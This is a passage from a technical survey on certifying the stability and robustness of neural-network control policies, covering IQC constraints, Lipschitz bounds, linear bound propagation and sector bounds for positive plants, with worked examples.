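Both $\tanh v$ and $v - \tanh v$ increase with $v$, so $w$ is an increasing function of $s$. The antiderivative $F$ of this function with $F(0) = 0$ is convex and non-negative, so each term is at least $F(s_t) - F(s_{t-1})$ and the sum is at least $F(s_k) \ge 0$. Because this holds for every finite $k$, the constraint is hard in Megretski and Rantzer's sense, and Theorem 2 can use it directly.

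Suppose a unit receives the input 1 twice and outputs 0 the first time and 1 the second. Both responses are in the sector $[0,1]$. But $s_0 = 1$ and $s_1 = 0$, so the sum is $0 + 1\cdot(0-1) = -1$, and the off-by-one constraint excludes this behaviour. A feedforward network with fixed weights can't behave this way, so excluding it doesn't rule out anything the network can do.

The constraint makes the program larger because the filter has to store the previous value of $s$ for each unit. For a plant with 4 states and a network with 64 units, the matrix $P$ grows from 4 rows to 68, and from 10 unknown entries to 2,346. The off-by-one constraint belongs to the Zames-Falb family, and adding the rest of the family would tighten the test further, but not always enough. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026), as its title states, concerns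 stable loops that even the full family cannot certify.

### Results for the pendulum and the car

For their inverted pendulum, Yin and colleagues write the gravity term as a linear part minus a perturbation, $\Delta(\theta) = \theta - \sin\theta$. They assume that the angle stays within 0.73 rad of upright. On that interval the perturbation lies in the sector $[0, 0.087]$ and its slope in $[0, 0.255]$, so a local sector and an off-by-one constraint describe it closely. They model the motor torque limit as a saturation, which has its own local sector. The resulting ellipsoid satisfies the containment conditions for the network's inputs and the angle, so the assumptions hold for every trajectory that starts inside it.

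The certified region is therefore within 42 degrees of upright. The motor can hold a stationary pendulum against gravity up to about 72 degrees from upright, so a good policy could recover from there. We can't tell how much of the difference between these angles is due to the test and how much to the trained policy.

The earlier version of the paper shows how much a certificate depends on the model. That version left out the torque limit and assumed angles up to 2.5 rad, or 143 degrees. Over that range the perturbation fills the much wider sector $[0, 0.76]$, and the program was still feasible. If the resulting ellipsoid contains initial states at rest beyond 72 degrees, the model converges from those states, but a pendulum with a 0.7 Nm motor would fall.

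The second example is a car that has to keep its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. Its four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The policy again has two layers of 32 tanh units, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. On top of this, Yin and colleagues allow an unknown linear system with gain up to 0.1 to distort the steering, so the actual steering signal may differ from the command by up to 10 percent of its size, with any delay or lag. They analysed the car on a straight road with and without off-by-one constraints on the tanh units:

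| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $P_x$ (smaller is better) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| $\det(P_x^{-1})$ (larger is better) | $3.2 \times 10^5$ | $1.1 \times 10^6$ |
| Largest feasible input bound $\delta$ | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The trace and the determinant are for $\delta = 0.6$. The determinant is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume, although Yin and colleagues describe it as proportional to the volume. It rises by a factor of 3.4, so the volume rises by a factor of about 1.85. In four dimensions, that is about 17 percent in each direction on average.

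That is a modest improvement, but the difference in volume could be larger with each method at its own best $\delta$, because the off-by-one constraints also allow a larger input bound. The first-layer sectors are $[0.87, 1]$ at $\delta = 0.67$ and loosen to $[0.63, 1]$ at $\delta = 1.4$. The program can remain feasible with these looser sectors because the added constraints exclude much of the time-varying behaviour that the sectors allow.

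### Ellipsoids, models and the true region

Ellipsoids are convenient for the solver but often fit the region of attraction poorly. If the true region were a box and the test found the largest ellipsoid inside it, the ellipsoid would cover 79 percent of the box with 2 states, 31 percent with 4, and 0.03 percent with 12. For a plant with many states, a small certified volume may therefore be due more to the ellipsoid's shape than to the policy.

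*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the size of a region-of-attraction estimate depends strongly on the choice of Lyapunov function and its level, so it uses a neural network as the Lyapunov function. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (2026) starts from an ellipsoid and trains a network to describe a larger region of another shape. An intermediate step enlarges the ellipsoid by checking points on a grid, which the paper calls non-formal. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also sample points, on the boundary of each candidate ellipsoid, to test whether their Lyapunov function decreases there. Using the actual network at those points avoids the looseness of sector bounds, but the function could increase between samples, whereas the matrix conditions of Yin and colleagues cover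 every point of their ellipsoid.

That proof still holds only for the model and for perturbations that satisfy the chosen constraint. The pendulum analysis covers the sine term and the torque limit, but it assumes the mass, length and friction are known exactly and describes the state only at the sampling instants.

In the car's model, the sideways force of a tyre is proportional to its slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it moves. This is a good approximation for slip angles of a few degrees. But if a car travelling straight ahead steered at the full 30 degrees, the model would give a sideways acceleration of 39 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. Road tyres can't produce that much force, and the error is far larger than the 10 percent that the certificate allows for the steering. If the certified region contains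 states where the policy steers this hard, the proof is correct for the model in those states but doesn't apply to the car.

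## Computing certified derivative bounds for a given network, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 certificate takes derivative bounds as given, and Jin and Lavaei inferred theirs partly from the states their policies visited in training, which can miss the extremes. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, tested $10^7$ random pairs of inputs on networks that predict the water levels of three connected tanks. The steepest response among these samples was always below the steepest that a gradient search found, and the gap grew with the length of the input sequence. When the weights are known, one can prove bounds that hold throughout a region.

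### The product of layer norms

A feedforward network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ has the Jacobian

$$J(x) = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_i(x)$ holds the slopes of the activation functions in layer $i$ at the state $x$. For tanh and ReLU these slopes lie between 0 and 1, so no $D_i$ lengthens a vector. The length of the output change is therefore at most $\|W_L\|\cdots\|W_1\|$ times that of the input change, where $\|W_i\|$ is the largest factor by which $W_i$ can stretch a vector.

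This bound takes little compute and is always valid, but it treats each layer as if its input lay in the direction that the layer stretches most. For example, a network with two inputs, two tanh units and two outputs might have $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,2)$. Each matrix has norm 2, so the bound is their product, 4. But the second layer shrinks the signal that the first amplifies, and vice versa, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.2.

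The error in the product-of-norms bound can multiply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested a network with 30 layers of 128 units for which this bound is about $3 \times 10^{10}$, while the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre of their test region is 0.0015. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so for large networks the practical aim is a tighter upper bound.

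### The derivative at one point

The chain rule gives a policy's exact Jacobian at a single state. Markolf and Stursberg, in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks* (2021), use this for policies with smooth activation functions. They adjust the output bias so that the origin is an equilibrium, compute the policy's Jacobian there in closed form, and insert it into the linearized closed loop. If all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix have negative real parts, the origin is exponentially stable. Solving a linear equation involving the same matrix for $P$ then gives a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$.

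The proof covers only some neighbourhood of the origin, and the derivative at the origin doesn't reveal how large it is. Consider the policy

$$\pi(x) = W_2\tanh(W_1x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0.4 \end{bmatrix},$$

on the plant $\dot x_1 = 0.1x_1 + \pi(x)$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$. At the origin every tanh slope is 1 and the Jacobian is $W_2W_1 = (-1.2,\,-0.1)$. The linearized loop has eigenvalues $-1.1$ and $-1$, so it is comfortably stable. But the policy's output can never exceed 1.4 in magnitude, so if $x_1$ starts above 14, the term $0.1x_1$ wins and the state diverges.

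Markolf and Stursberg therefore add a separate step. They use interval arithmetic to find the states where $V$ decreases, and look for a set of such states that trajectories can't leave.

### The interval chain rule

The chain rule also works with intervals in place of numbers. The calculation has three steps:

- Bound the input of every unit over the region, for example by interval bound propagation.
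- Bound the slope of every activation function over its input interval.
- Multiply the matrices in the formula for $J$, with each slope replaced by its interval.

In the example, let both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$. The inputs of the two units are $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $-0.5x_1 + x_2$, so both lie in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. On this interval the slope of tanh is largest at zero, where it is 1, and smallest at the ends, where it is $1 - \tanh^2(1.5) \approx 0.181$. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two slopes, the partial derivatives are

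$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_1} = -s_1 - 0.2\,s_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_2} = -0.5\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2.$$

Inserting the extreme slopes gives the bounds below. The exact ranges come from a direct numerical search, which is easy with two inputs.

| | Global slopes $[0,1]$ | Local slopes $[0.181,1]$ | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\partial\pi/\partial x_1$ | $[-1.2,\ 0]$ | $[-1.2,\ -0.217]$ | $[-1.2,\ -0.338]$ |
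| $\partial\pi/\partial x_2$ | $[-0.5,\ 0.4]$ | $[-0.428,\ 0.310]$ | $[-0.392,\ 0.268]$ |

The local bounds prove that the first derivative is negative throughout the square, and this is enough to certify the unstable plant. Let $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. By the averaged-Jacobian identity, $\pi(x) = \delta_1x_1 + \delta_2x_2$ for some $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ within the bounds, so

$$\dot V = 2(0.1 + \delta_1)x_1^2 + 2\delta_2x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2 \le -0.23\,x_1^2 + 0.86\,|x_1x_2| - 2x_2^2,$$

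which is negative at every nonzero state in the square. The unit disk lies inside the square and $V$ decreases, so every trajectory that starts in the disk stays there and converges. The global bounds allow $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0$, which leaves $x_1$ growing, so they can't certify anything here. Nor can the product of layer norms. It equals 1.204, which happens to be the exact Lipschitz constant of this policy, but it says nothing about signs.

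The local bounds are still wider than the exact ranges because the interval calculation allows both slopes to be 0.181 at once. The first unit's input has magnitude 1.5 only at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where the second unit's input has magnitude 0.5. Cutting the square into four quadrants and bounding each separately lowers the upper limit of the first derivative from $-0.217$ to $-0.265$. Finer cuts bring this limit closer to the exact value of $-0.338$, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs.

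In deeper networks, the order of multiplication also matters. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tanh x + 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tanh x + 3), \qquad |x| \le 1.5.$$

Both ReLU inputs are always positive, so $f$ is constant. If we multiply from the input side, both ReLU units receive the slope interval $[0.181, 1]$, and subtracting one copy from the other gives $[-0.819, 0.819]$. If we multiply from the output side, the weights $1$ and $-1$ cancel first, and the result is exactly zero. Contraction tests that keep the whole interval Jacobian also depend on the order of multiplication.

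### LipSDP and its correction

In 2019 Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite program. It applies the slope bound of each unit to the difference between two network inputs. Write $\Delta x$ for this difference and $\Delta w$ for the resulting change in the units' outputs. For one hidden layer with slopes in $[0,1]$, the program looks for the smallest $\rho$ and a multiplier matrix $T$ with

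$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ TW_1 & W_2^\top W_2 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

Let $T$ be diagonal, with entries $t_i \ge 0$. Multiplying by $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ on both sides gives

$$|W_2\Delta w|^2 - \rho\,|\Delta x|^2 + 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta w_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \le 0,$$

where $\Delta v = W_1\Delta x$. Every term of the sum is non-negative by the slope bound, so the output change is at most $\sqrt\rho\,|\Delta x|$.

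In the example with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,0.1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,2)$, the multipliers $t_1 = 0.01$ and $t_2 = 4$ give $\rho = 0.04$, and therefore a Lipschitz bound of $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.2$, which is exact. A variant that needs less computation uses one multiplier for the whole layer. Its best choice, $t_1 = t_2 = 2.005$, gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.005, which is about half the product of norms but about ten times the true value.

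The original program also allowed matrices $T$ with off-diagonal entries, which couple pairs of units in the hope of a tighter bound. Later counterexamples showed that this step is invalid, because coupling constraints don't extend to the changes between two network inputs. A network with two ReLU units is enough to break the program:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Here $W_1 = (1,1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1,-1)$. The coupled multiplier

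$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

makes the off-diagonal blocks zero, and the lower right block becomes $-T$, which is negative semidefinite. The matrix inequality then holds with $\rho = 0$, which would mean that $f$ is constant. In fact $f$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. With diagonal multipliers the program gives $\rho = 1$, which is correct.

Xu and Sivaranjani state the theorem with diagonal multipliers only. Anyone who relies on a bound from older LipSDP code should check which form of multiplier the code used.

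### Constraints on the whole map over a region

LipSDP as published in 2019 gives a single number for all inputs. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab generalize it in two ways. They replace the global slopes with local ones that hold over a region, and they certify any quadratic inequality

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix}^\top Q_f \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix} \ge 0,$$

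where $\Delta x$ is the difference between any two inputs in the region and $\Delta f$ is the resulting change in the output. If a weighted sum of the layers' slope constraints never exceeds this quadratic form, the form is non-negative too. A Lipschitz bound is one choice of $Q_f$. Another is the sector matrix with limits $l$ and $u$, applied to one output while only one input varies, which gives a lower and an upper bound on a single partial derivative and so can fix its sign. For a network with one hidden layer, the result is the same as from the interval chain rule.

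Hashemi and colleagues tested the local bound on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 ReLU units. For one image of a digit, they looked for the largest change per pixel that provably can't alter the classification:

| | Lipschitz constant | Certified change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global slopes | 14.4 | 0.028 |
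| Local slopes | 6.75 | 0.059 |

The local constant depends on the size of the region, and the region has to be as large as the change it certifies, so the second value was found by bisection. In random tanh networks, the local constant approached the global one as the region grew.

They also applied the method to a closed loop with an unstable double integrator and $|u| \le 1$. Fazlyab and colleagues had proved that the state of this plant, under an earlier policy, never leaves a square of half-width 0.65. The new policy has two layers of 32 ReLU units and was trained on 6,284 sampled states to imitate model predictive control. Their program searches for a quadratic $V$ that does not increase anywhere in the square $|x_1|, |x_2| \le \epsilon$, and the largest feasible $\epsilon$ was 0.669. The certified set is the largest ellipse $V \le \beta$ inside that square, so its area is at most 1.41,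 compared with 1.69 for the earlier square. The networks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods.

The condition in this experiment is $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k))$, which keeps the state in the ellipse but does not prove convergence. To prove convergence, $V$ has to shrink by a fixed factor at each step. Sectors centred on the equilibrium would have been enough in place of the slope constraints.

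### One layer at a time

The LipSDP matrix has rows for every unit in the network, and solving for all multipliers together becomes slow for deep networks. However, each layer's block is connected only to those of its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to eliminate the layers one after another. Let $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ hold the lower and upper slope limits of layer $i$, let $S_i = D_\alpha + D_\beta$, and let $\Lambda_i$ be the diagonal matrix of its multipliers. Starting from $M_0 = I$, they compute

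$$X_{i-1} = M_{i-1} + W_i^\top D_\alpha\Lambda_iD_\beta W_i, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_iS_iW_iX_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top S_i\Lambda_i.$$

The matrix $M_i$ carries everything that later layers need to know about the first $i$ layers. For each layer, the algorithm does the following:

- It takes the diagonal of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$. The square root of entry $k$ bounds how fast the input of unit $k$ can change with the network's input.
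- It multiplies this rate by the radius of the input region, a ball, and adds and subtracts the result from the unit's value at the centre. This gives an interval for the unit's input, and from it the slope limits.
- It solves a small semidefinite program for the multipliers that make $M_i$ as large as possible compared with $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}$.

After the last hidden layer, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of $W_LM_{L-1}^{-1}W_L^\top$.

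A network with one unit, input weight $w$, output weight $u$ and activation slopes in $[0,\beta]$ shows how the recursion works. Here $M_1 = \lambda - \tfrac14\beta^2w^2\lambda^2$, which reaches its maximum of $1/(\beta^2w^2)$ at $\lambda = 2/(\beta^2w^2)$. The resulting bound is $\beta|wu|$, the largest absolute slope the network can have under these assumptions.

The paper misprints the upper slope limit of tanh on $[a,b]$ as the slope at whichever end is nearer to zero. This is wrong when $a<0<b$, because the maximum slope is then 1, at zero. On $[-1.5,1.5]$ the printed formula gives 0.181 for both limits, so an implementation that used it would treat the unit as exactly linear, with a slope less than a fifth of the true maximum.

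The method has three versions. The most accurate uses one multiplier per unit, a faster one uses one per layer, and the fastest replaces the semidefinite programs with explicit formulas. Their running time grows about linearly with depth. For the largest experiments, Xu and Sivaranjani generated random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units and took a ball of radius 1 as the input region. LipSDP applied to the whole network exceeded their one-hour time limit, so they compared their method with a version of LipSDP that splits the network into 10-layer pieces and multiplies the constants of the pieces. The most accurate version of their method, running on one processor core, took about as long as the split version of LipSDP running on three. The explicit formulas took negligible time.

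For a network with 40 layers of 100 units, the new bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than that of split LipSDP, and for one with 60 layers of 120 units it was more than $10^9$ times smaller. Only part of this improvement comes from using local slopes, because split LipSDP multiplies the constants of separate pieces, which makes its bound loose in the same way as the product of norms. On smaller networks of up to 25 layers, where LipSDP could run on the whole network, the two bounds were often similarly tight.

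The bound depends strongly on the region's size. For the 30-layer network whose product of norms is $3 \times 10^{10}$, the bound fell sharply once the radius was down to $1/25$, and for still smaller balls it approached 0.0015, the exact value at the centre. The network's leaky ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, so in a small enough ball no unit changes sign and the whole network is linear. A region of attraction usually has to be much larger than that, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions.

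Their theorem also applies to a single input and output with the other inputs fixed, which gives a separate bound on each partial derivative. These bounds are symmetric about zero, so they can supply Jin and Lavaei's constraint with the maximum size of each derivative but not its sign.

### When local slopes hardly change the Lipschitz constant

Hamelbeck and Schiffer adapted LipSDP to recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back at every step. They unroll the network over $N$ steps into a feedforward network with $N$ layers that share the same weights. They treat the initial internal state as an additional input, because it often contains errors when a controller restarts its model. Interval bound propagation, starting from normalized measurements in $[-1,1]$, then gives the local slopes.

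They trained 100 networks on the tank model and compared the certified constants with those from a gradient search, which are lower bounds on the true constants. For a single step, the certified constant was less than 1 percent above the lower bound. For sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap levelled off at about 30 percent. Using local slopes reduced the certified constant by only 1.1 percent on average.

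Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute this to the steepness of tanh near zero, a region the normalized inputs don't exclude. If a unit's interval contains zero, its upper slope limit stays at 1 and only the lower limit improves. Similarly, in the two-input policy above, the steepest slope was $-1.2$ with either set of bounds, but the upper limit moved from 0 to $-0.217$, which made the certificate possible. The derivative bounds can therefore improve substantially even when the Lipschitz constant improves only slightly.

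### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

Intervals discard the fact that all units depend on the same state. *Linear bound propagation* keeps part of this information by bounding every quantity between two linear functions of the state. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN, a widely used form of this method, in 2018.

Linear bounds are tighter than intervals for the small network with weights 1 and $-2$. When both first-layer units receive the same input $z$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, intervals limit the magnitude of the second-layer input to 1.39, three times the true limit of 0.46. On this range, $\tanh z$ is within 0.0142 of $0.924z$, so the second-layer input, $\tanh z - 2\tanh z$, is within 0.043 of $-0.924z$. Linear bounds therefore limit its magnitude to 0.51.

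The benefit of linear bounds over intervals depends on carrying the linear functions back to the network's input. Hashemi and colleagues used linear bounds to bound the inputs of their units, but converted them back to intervals after every layer. Interval propagation is already exact for one layer over a box of independent values, so their procedure can't be tighter than plain intervals.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bound propagation to derivatives. An earlier method by Wicker and colleagues bounded the gradient with intervals, working backwards from the last layer. Vertovec and colleagues also work backwards, but they compute lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian that are linear in the state.

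The difficulty is that the Jacobian is a product of matrices that all vary with the state, and a product of two linear functions is not linear. They solve this with *McCormick relaxation*. If $a \ge \underline a$ and $b \ge \underline b$, then $(a - \underline a)(b - \underline b) \ge 0$, and so

$$ab \ge \underline a\,b + a\,\underline b - \underline a\,\underline b.$$

The right side is linear in $a$ and $b$. The upper limits $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ give a second lower bound in the same way, and mixed pairs of limits give two upper bounds. For $a = x$ and $b = 1-x$ with $x$ in $[0,1]$, interval bounds give only $ab \le 1$. The two McCormick upper bounds are $x$ and $1-x$, which average to 0.5 everywhere, while the true maximum is 0.25. Vertovec and colleagues use this average in all their experiments, although choosing the weights in the average separately for each region could tighten the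 result.

They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and split any simplex where the bounds are inconclusive along its longest edge. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once. The networks in their experiments are barrier functions with tanh units rather than policies, but the Jacobian of a policy has the same form. They verified all six networks completely and compared the times with those of dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions:

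| Units per hidden layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

The last network took 15 times as long as the one with 512 units, even though it is much smaller, because it needed over 300 times as many regions. For this method, the plant and the condition to be proved can affect the running time more than the size of the network does.

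### Checking the decrease of V without derivative bounds

If a program can bound the Jacobian this way, it can also bound the quantity that the proof is ultimately about. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that accepts any function composed of supported elementary operations. For a discrete-time loop $x(k+1) = f(x(k), \pi(x(k)))$, the user enters the expression

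$$F(x) = V(x) - V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)$$

and a box of states. The verifier computes a linear function $a^\top x + b$ that lies below $F$ on the box. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to find, since each coordinate goes to one of its two limits depending on the sign of its coefficient. If the minimum is positive, $V$ decreases everywhere in the box. If it isn't, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation, with tens of thousands of pieces in parallel. It can also handle the Jacobians that continuous-time conditions require. Some certificates from 2024 onward instead use bounds of this kind to compute one sector for a whole policy.

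Checking $F$ directly avoids the loss from replacing the policy with all functions that satisfy its bounds. The difficulty is at the equilibrium, where $F$ is zero. Near it, $F$ is so small that any error in the linear bounds can outweigh it, and splitting the box doesn't help with the piece that contains the equilibrium. Li and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. In their example, the verifier has to prove

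$$V(x(k+1)) \le 0.9\,V(x(k)) + 10^{-6}.$$

As long as the state stays in the box, this brings $V$ down to about $10^{-5}$, but it doesn't prove convergence to zero. Markolf and Stursberg had the same problem with interval arithmetic, and proved only that the state reaches a small set around the origin and stays there.

Derivative bounds do not have this problem, because they limit the policy's response in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. In the two-input example, the bound on $\dot V$ was a quadratic form, which is negative arbitrarily close to the origin. An analyst can therefore use derivative bounds in a small region around the equilibrium and check $F$ directly everywhere else. The combined proof is complete if the direct check shows that every trajectory reaches a level set of $V$ inside that region.

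## Sector bounds on the whole policy for positive and uncertain plants, 2024 to 2026

With a sector bound on the whole policy, the size of the stability test depends only on the plant, not on the number of neurons, as in Jin and Lavaei's 2018 certificate. Starting in 2024, researchers at Northeastern University returned to whole-policy bounds for a class of plants with an unusually simple stability test.

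### Positive plants and the two ends of the sector

A linear plant $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, $y = Cx$ is *positive* if its state and output stay non-negative whenever the starting state and the inputs are non-negative. Typical states are amounts, such as populations, concentrations or water levels. The plant is positive exactly when $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries and $A$ is a *Metzler matrix*, meaning its off-diagonal entries are non-negative. The diagonal entries may be negative because a quantity that has reached zero cannot decay further. A matrix $A$ is *Hurwitz* if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, which makes every solution of $\dot x = Ax$ converge to zero.

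For non-negative measurements, a sector bound on a policy with several inputs and outputs is a pair of inequalities that hold entry by entry:

$$S_1y \le \pi(y) \le S_2y \quad \text{for all } y \ge 0.$$

With $B$ and $C$ non-negative, the closed loop converges exponentially from every non-negative starting state if

- $A + BS_1C$ is Metzler, and
- $A + BS_2C$ is Hurwitz.

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, credit this theorem to Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2022). It is a version of Aizerman's conjecture, which is false in general because a nonlinear function can act like a gain that varies over time in a way that destabilizes the system.

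The lower end of the sector keeps the state non-negative. Since $\dot x \ge (A + BS_1C)x$, a state variable that reaches zero has a non-negative rate of change and cannot become negative. The upper end then limits growth:

$$\dot x = Ax + B\pi(Cx) \le (A + BS_2C)\,x = Mx.$$

Because $M$ is Metzler and Hurwitz, there is a vector $v$ with positive entries such that all entries of $v^\top M$ are negative. The function $V = v^\top x$ is therefore a Lyapunov function on the non-negative states, with $\dot V \le v^\top Mx < 0$. It is linear rather than quadratic, and solving $v^\top M = -(1,\dots,1)$ gives a suitable $v$ without a semidefinite program.

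The same $V$ works for every policy in the sector, even one that changes with time, so switching between gains cannot destabilize the loop. Switching destabilized the earlier spring example because the mass kept passing through zero, which a positive system cannot do. The Hurwitz condition is also necessary, since the sector contains the linear policy $\pi(y) = S_2y$.

### A pest population as a small case

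Let $x_1$ be the number of young insects and $x_2$ the number of adults, both in thousands. Each adult produces two young per unit of time, the young mature at rate 1, and adults die at rate 1. A policy counts the adults and decides how many young to remove:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 2x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad u = \pi(x_2).$$

For the linear policy $u = sx_2$ the closed-loop matrix is

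$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2+s \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix is Metzler when $s \ge -2$, which means that the policy never removes young faster than they hatch. In that range its eigenvalues are $-1 \pm \sqrt{2+s}$, so it is Hurwitz when $s < -1$, which means that the policy removes more than half of the young that hatch. The theorem certifies every policy whose sector lies within $[-2, -1)$.

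The policy $u = -2\tanh x_2$ qualifies only for small populations. On $0 \le x_2 \le 1.5$, its sector is $[-2, -1.21]$. With $v = (1, 0.9)$, the function $V = x_1 + 0.9x_2$ decreases at a rate of at least $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$. If $V$ starts at or below $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, $x_2$ cannot exceed 1.5, so the sector bound remains valid and the population dies out.

At $x_2 \approx 1.92$, the line from the origin to the policy's graph has slope $-1$, and the loop has a second equilibrium with 1.92 thousand insects of each kind. If both numbers start slightly higher, the population grows without limit.

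### A global sector from the weights

To use the theorem with a network, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami derived a sector for the whole network from its weights. For tanh or ReLU units without biases, each unit's output is at most as large in magnitude as its input. Replacing every weight by its absolute value and multiplying the layers together therefore gives

$$-\Gamma y \le \pi(y) \le \Gamma y, \qquad \Gamma = |W_{q+1}|\cdots|W_2||W_1|,$$

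where $q$ is the number of hidden layers. A bias would generally make the output nonzero at $y = 0$, and then no sector through the origin could contain it.

Their example is the plant

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 1 \\ 3 & -5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = I,$$

with a tanh network trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost. The reported sector is $\pm[2.75, 1.47]$. With these numbers $A - B\Gamma$ is Metzler and $A + B\Gamma$ has eigenvalues of about $-0.42$ and $-6.74$, so both conditions hold. The matrix and eigenvalues printed in the paper instead fit a sector near $\pm[0.83, 1.18]$, which also passes.

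For the smaller network, with two layers of 10 units, the method took 25 microseconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for the IQC method of Yin and colleagues. Adding units and a layer barely changed the time. The reported sector for the smaller network, $\pm[2.65, 1.61]$, limits the policy's gain to about 3.1, while the product of layer norms gives a bound of 5.83. The sector bound may not stay tighter for wide networks, because taking absolute values removes all cancellation between weights. In a layer with a 64 by 64 matrix of random Gaussian weights, taking absolute values roughly triples the norm.

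With a symmetric sector and a non-negative $B\Gamma C$, $A$ can pass the global test only if it is already Metzler and Hurwitz. This restricts the method more than the paper suggests, since Montazeri Hedesh and Siami stress that only the closed loop, not the plant, needs to be positive. The test therefore proves that the network does not destabilize an already stable plant. In the example, the uncontrolled plant decays at a rate of 3.27, and the certificate guarantees a rate of only 0.42 with the network in the loop.

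The symmetry also lets the proof cover all starting states, not only the non-negative ones. The weights limit $|\pi(y)|$ to $\Gamma|y|$ for measurements of any sign, so the magnitudes of the states obey the same upper bound $M$.

### A local sector, one layer at a time

An unstable plant needs a sector that excludes zero. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues obtain one by restricting the measurements to a bounded set. They carry two linear functions through the network, $Ly$ and $Uy$, which bound the input of every unit from below and above:

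- In the first layer both functions equal $W_1y$, so there is no error yet.
- Interval bound propagation gives the range of each unit's input over the set. If that range doesn't cross zero, the slopes of the chords from the origin to its two ends bound the unit's output. If it does cross zero, the method uses slope 1 and the absolute values of $L$ and $U$.
- At the next weight matrix, positive weights carry lower bounds to lower bounds, and negative weights exchange lower and upper bounds.

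For the policy $\pi(y) = -2\tanh y + 0.5\tanh 2y$ on $0 \le y \le 1$, the first unit's output lies between $0.76y$ and $y$, and the second unit's between $0.96y$ and $2y$. The policy is therefore in the local sector $[-1.52, -0.52]$. Its exact sector is about $[-1.10, -1]$, and the global method gives $[-3, 3]$. The local sector is about ten times as wide as the exact one, but it still proves that the policy always pushes in the right direction.

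CROWN's linear bounds and plain intervals can't directly replace a sector bound. A CROWN bound generally includes a constant offset, and an interval has only constant bounds, so neither shrinks to zero at the equilibrium as a sector does. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues plot all three kinds of bound for one network. The plot shows how their shapes differ but doesn't quantify their relative tightness.

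They tested the local method on

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -7 & 5 \\ 6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

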